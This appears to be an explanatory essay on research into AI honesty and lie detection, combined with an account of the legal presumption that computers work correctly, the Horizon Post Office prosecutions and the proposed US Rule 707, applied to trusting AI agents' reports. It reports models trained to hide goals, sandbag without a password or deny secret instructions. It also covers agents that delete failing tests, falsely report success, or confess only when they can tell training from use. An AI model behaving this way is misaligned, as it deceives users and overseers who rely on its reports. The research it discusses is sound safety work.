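*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compared many techniques on the same models. It used five settings in which a model makes false statements even though there is evidence that it has the correct information. Two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The other three used models trained to hide a goal, to deny following a secret instruction, or to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password.

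The training excluded the subject of the lies, because honesty matters most where developers can't check the answers. At first the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples, in which a model responds honestly to prompts that encourage deception, raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for only honest text raised it to 65%.

Results varied widely around the average. In three of the settings, the best method reached an honesty rate of around 80% or more. The model with the hidden goal was much harder to change, and fine-tuning for honesty raised its rate to only 36%. More complicated methods, such as adjusting a model's internal activity towards honesty, did worse overall than fine-tuning and prompting.

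Wang and colleagues also asked the models to detect their own lies. They quoted a conversation to the model and had it score how likely the conversation was to contain a false statement. On average, the model scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With fine-tuning and prompting for honesty, this rose to 88%. Asking the model in a follow-up question whether it had just lied worked less well.

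Most of these lies came from models that researchers had trained or prompted to deceive, and detection might work differently on lies that arise in other ways. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor sensitive political topics. For instance, these models often refuse to answer or make false claims when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. But they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the information.

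The researchers selected 90 questions that produced many false answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, and used an uncensored model to compile over 1,500 relevant facts. They collected ten answers to each question and counted how many of the facts the answers contained. Three methods were the most reliable:

- having the model continue a piece of ordinary text, without the format that marks a conversation with an assistant
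- showing it 16 earlier questions with truthful answers before asking the sensitive one
- fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty, none of them about the censored topics

Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model raised the share of facts that appeared from 26% to 73%. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting concealment without making the model more honest. Showing a model 16 random chat questions unrelated to truthfulness also made its answers more truthful. A method like this can still help an auditor recover facts, but its success is weak evidence that the model would volunteer them in ordinary use.

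The Chinese models were good at recognising that their own answers were false when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work, and did almost as well as an uncensored model. Asking the models directly was less dependable. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements, it reported such statements more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

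A developer could use the same technique to check a work report. They would give a fresh copy of the agent the command log and the closing message, present both as another system's work, and ask whether the message matches the log. Most of the evidence for this technique comes from questions about facts and concealed instructions, so the developer would first need to test it on reports with known errors.

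### More honest or more thorough

A model may confess to more of its failures because it no longer lies about them, or because it checks its work more carefully and describes faults more clearly. Both changes help users, but only the first is evidence about what the model will report when it has an incentive to lie.

The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are fairly good evidence that the models became more honest. Instructions, training or other pressure pushed the models to conceal something, and they often did until the researchers intervened. OpenAI's tests pressured the model to misbehave in its answer but didn't clearly pressure it to lie in the confession, so confession training may have had few lies to remove.

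OpenAI's results suggest that much of the improvement came from thoroughness. The largest change Barak and colleagues found was from uncertainty about misbehaviour to a definite admission. OpenAI also attributes almost all the remaining misses to ambiguous instructions or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed. The model probably didn't just learn the training judge's preferences, because the follow-up tests used a separate judge with a definition of the particular misbehaviour.

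Running confession training on a model that initially gives dishonest confessions would be more informative. Researchers could also ask for the report in an ordinary follow-up question, to test whether the special confession format matters. One hope for the format is that the model learns to treat confessions as separate from its other outputs, so that habits it learned from other rewards don't carry over.

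Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea by training an "honest-only" persona with its own marker in the text. They also tried giving the persona a distinctive writing style, and training the ordinary assistant to lie while the persona told the truth. None of these versions clearly did better than training the ordinary assistant to be honest. The models still sometimes lied when using the honest-only persona, and training the persona also made their ordinary answers more honest, so the two weren't fully separate.

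*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest persona separate from the main model by storing it in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't damage the main model's performance. But the persona may not report everything the main model knew, and this still needs testing.

The most useful lesson for developers comes from Li and colleagues' experiment with the second reply. Training a model to admit mistakes it already admits may teach it very little. A company that wants fewer false reports of success should look for sessions in which its agent hid a failed test, and train on those.

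### Systems with a reason to conceal

An honest confession carries no penalty for the model during OpenAI's training, but it might in use. For example, an agent that had deleted a failing test to get a "build passed" label would lose the label if it confessed. If the agent could tell training from use, it might confess only in training, and no one could detect this from its training record.

Developers can also train concealment into a model, by accident or on purpose. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Further training against confession made the models admit these behaviours less often, including on prompts that weren't in the training data. If a company rewards honest confessions but penalises admissions of failure elsewhere in training, the two may work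 against each other.

There is some evidence that consistent concealment doesn't develop easily. In Wang and colleagues' study, models trained to lie could often still recognise their lies in another context. But nobody had trained them to keep up the lies across contexts, and Wang and colleagues didn't try hard to build a model that would.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model would struggle to suppress a strong enough habit of reporting, even if reporting worked against its goal. Their results in the scenario without instructions to misbehave give this some support. But a capable system might avoid triggering the habit by describing its misconduct to itself as legitimate, much as the adversarial prompts described the hidden task as routine.

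The assumption that telling the truth is easier than telling a convincing lie is most plausible for simple matters. If an agent admits that it edited a test, the judge can confirm this from the version history, and a denial would contradict that record. When an agent explains its reasons, the judge has no such record to check, and an invented reason may be as easy to produce as the real one.

Barak and colleagues note that, when confessing, a model might honestly answer its developers' questions but reveal nothing about what they didn't think to ask. For example, if no instruction mentioned a particular test, a confession about following instructions may not reveal that the agent skipped it.

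## The legal presumption that a computer works correctly

Even an agent trained to confess will make some reports that its user can't check, and the user needs a rule for whether to believe them. Courts have long needed a similar rule for machines. When a bank's computer prints an account balance, usually nobody in the courtroom knows whether the computer was working properly, and the judge has to decide whether to accept the figure anyway. Since the 1980s, English law has first required proof that the computer was working properly and then presumed that it was. Under that presumption, courts convicted hundreds of people on false computer evidence.

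### Who has to produce the evidence

In court, a rebuttable presumption (one that gives way to contrary evidence) settles who must produce evidence, and who loses if nobody does.

In *R v Shephard*, an English shoplifting case that reached the House of Lords in 1992, a store's till rolls showed no sale of the goods in the defendant's possession. If neither side had any evidence about whether the tills worked, the defendant would lose on that point under a legal presumption that they did, because the court would accept the rolls. If the law instead required proof, the court would disregard the rolls and the prosecution would lose on that point.

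English courts currently presume that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if anyone can show that the software may not have been working, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. The prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who can't cast doubt on a computer's figure has little left to argue if that figure is the only evidence that money is missing.

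### Section 69 and its repeal

The earlier default put the burden on the party offering the evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document's accuracy.

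The courts made these conditions fairly easy to meet. In *Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence about the tills and held that a witness who knew how a computer normally worked didn't have to be an expert. In a 1997 drink-driving case, *DPP v McKeown*, the clock in a breath-testing machine was wrong by more than an hour. The House of Lords still allowed the alcohol reading, because the clock had no effect on it.

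In the same year the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from errors in the data entered, and that section 69 did little about the second kind. It was also concerned about parties who relied on records from someone else's computer and couldn't easily prove that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000. The courts then applied to computers an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments are in working order.

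The Law Commission's argument holds for a breath-testing machine that prints an impossible figure, but not for an accounting system that produces a false, believable balance. The Post Office was installing such a system in its branches at the time.

### The Horizon prosecutions

The system was called Horizon, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. Most Post Office branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who entered each sale and regularly counted their cash and stock. Horizon calculated how much the branch should have. If the count came to less, the accounts showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay it.

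Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

Even a calculation that needs only addition and subtraction, such as how much cash a branch should hold, can give the wrong answer if the list of transactions is wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to have frozen, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the accounts showed a £24,000 shortfall that did not exist.

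A subpostmaster could see only a limited record of the branch's transactions. Fujitsu held the full records and a log of known errors. Its staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed some evidence that Horizon might have gone wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for records of Horizon's faults. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that was producing wrong balances at dozens of branches and, according to notes of the discussion, its possible effect on legal cases. Nobody told her lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

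Many other defendants never tested the computer evidence. A subpostmaster who couldn't explain or pay a shortfall often signed accounts that showed a correct balance so that the branch could open the next day. This was false accounting, and many pleaded guilty to it to avoid a charge of theft.

The Post Office had a strong interest in the outcome. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it stood to recover the money. Its whole branch network also depended on Horizon, and admitting that the system produced false shortfalls would have put its earlier convictions in doubt. After Misra's conviction, one of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

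More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

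Horizon was probably right nearly all the time, but that is a poor guide to the cases that came to court, because prosecutors look only at shortfalls. Suppose 12,000 branches drew up accounts every month, and Horizon created a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets of accounts. That would be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 30 real thefts a year also showed up as large shortfalls, about a third of the large shortfalls would be false, even though Horizon got 99.99% of the accounts right.

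The Post Office's failure to disclose the error records also contributed to these convictions. It had a legal duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and the records would have given many defendants enough evidence to shift the burden. But without the presumption, the Post Office would have had to produce evidence that Horizon worked, even when the defendant knew nothing about its faults.

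### Why courts might still need a presumption

Many fraud, rape and serious sexual offence cases now involve computer evidence, as do driving offences, which courts handle in very large numbers. The UK Government notes that if Parliament brought back section 69 today, it could apply to everything from a commercial bank's accounting software to text messages and social media posts. In a trial that depends on a long exchange of messages, the prosecution might have to call witnesses about two phones, a messaging company's servers and the software that copied the messages, even if nobody disputed what the messages said. This burden would far outweigh the benefit of preventing errors.

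Section 69 could also hurt defendants, because it applied to any party in any proceedings. A man whose phone records placed him in another town would have had to prove that the phone company's computers were working. A large company can pay for an expert on its own system much more easily than he can pay for one on somebody else's.

These are good reasons not to require proof for every device, but they support a presumption only if people with real grounds for doubt can raise them. In the Horizon cases, courts sometimes went without proof because defendants had such grounds and didn't know it.

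### Reform in England and Wales

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable and how hard it was to rebut. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts like Horizon's, the output of programs that detect fraud or plagiarism, and automated hospital reports. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as emails, photographs and data copied from a phone.

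The government also put breathalyser readouts in the second group. This is a little odd, because a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal. The better argument for exempting it is that it does one narrow job and the government must approve each type of evidential breath-testing machine before the police can use it. Courts can then presume that a reading is correct because someone has tested that kind of machine, whereas nobody could have given that reason for trusting Horizon's accounts.

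The government took responses until 15 April 2025. On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated a computer evidence amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) has several of the speeches. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, thought the government had put the problem in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could argue their case without proper access to the system that made the error.

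By then the government seemed to be planning a smaller change through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted further work on the presumption itself. A change of procedure could still help a lot if it made prosecutors hand over a system's error records at the start, since much of the harm in the Horizon cases came from the lack of those records.

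Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. It was still in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office used an earlier faulty accounting program called Capture, and it didn't prevent prosecutions that relied on Capture. Beamish put the number of these cases at fewer than 30. The government has agreed to pay compensation, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

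American reformers have been working on a rule that would put the burden on the party offering the evidence. In federal courts, Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on an AI system has to meet that standard, but it is much less clear what happens when a non-expert witness simply repeats the system's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

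The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standard in Rule 702 if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet it. The draft exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", as quoted in Mondaq's *Safeguarding the Courtroom From AI-Generated Evidence*.

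This exemption was the draft's closest thing to a presumption about simple matters, and it was hard to define. In its explanatory note, the committee gave a mercury thermometer as an example. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, objected that a thermometer isn't a machine that generates evidence and that it is vastly different from a Google Maps search. It also doubted that all judges would follow the committee's intent and limit the rule to machines that imitate human thinking.

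Comments closed on 16 February 2026. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the response as mixed but helpful. Of 59 comments, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May the committee discussed a new draft that differed in several ways:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence.
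- It drops the exemption for simple instruments. Instead it exempts facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance from Google Maps.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- It requires advance notice to the other side.

Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether people independent of its developer have tested it, and whether the other side can get access to it. Horizon would have done badly on most of these. According to the note, a system whose workings nobody can explain will usually fail the test, but its user may overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate.

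The committee put the new draft to a panel of experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, without publishing it for comment. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the committee's next meeting for 14 April 2027.

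### How much doubt should shift the burden

The same American committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Under the draft, a court would not inquire into whether a video is fake just because a party says it is. If that party produces enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the video fake, the side offering the video would have to show that it is more likely than not genuine.

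The first threshold is hard to set. In the committee's discussion, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence of an undetectable fake. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant could shift the burden too easily by swearing he wasn't the person in the video. The committee is also unsure that courts need the rule yet, since only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with such a challenge.

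Shapiro's question applies equally to Horizon. In England, a defendant has to show only that the software may have been faulty. That may be easy for a defendant who has the logs, but it is impossible for one with no access to the system, so the same presumption can be fair in one case and very unfair in another.

### Applying the lessons to AI self-reports

Nothing rewarded Horizon for showing a shortfall, and its bugs could create surpluses as well. The errors did harm mainly because the Post Office, which had an interest in believing the shortfalls, decided which ones to pursue and what to disclose. A coding agent's errors can be skewed toward claiming success before anyone selects among them, because training may have rewarded such claims. The case for presuming that machines work depends on their faults being rare and unrelated to what anyone wants, and errors in an agent's claims that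 it finished the job may not meet the second condition.

The English presumption also covers the wrong fact for this purpose. A court presumes that the computer was operating properly, which for a calculator or a till is nearly the same as presuming that its output is correct. But a language model can operate exactly as its developers built it and still write "all tests pass" without having run any. The American draft is more useful here because it requires the party relying on the output to show that the output is reliable for the task, whether or not the system had a fault.

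The distinction between recorded and generated evidence applies quite well to AI agents. At the May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, accepted that an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but wanted more scrutiny when an AI tool uses the copy to infer who knew whom. An agent's command log is like the copy, while its closing message is like the inference. It is reasonable to presume that the log is complete and correct if separate software writes it and the agent can't edit it.

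Developers who use coding agents are usually better placed than the subpostmasters were, because they can open the log or rerun the tests. But they can't see the AI company's training records, its internal tests, or most other users' complaints. Not seeing other people's complaints seriously handicapped the subpostmasters, many of whom thought they were the only ones with unexplained shortfalls. A single false report looks like an accident to the developer who receives it, while the company may have thousands of similar reports and a commercial reason not to publish them.

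People who aren't developers may be much closer to the subpostmasters' position. Suppose a company's AI agent handles a customer's refund and reports, "I sent the customer the form on 3 May." The customer says that no form arrived. If the company presumes the report true and withholds its email log, the customer has to prove that the form was never sent, and only the company has the records that could show this. Requiring the company to produce the log would settle the question in a few minutes.
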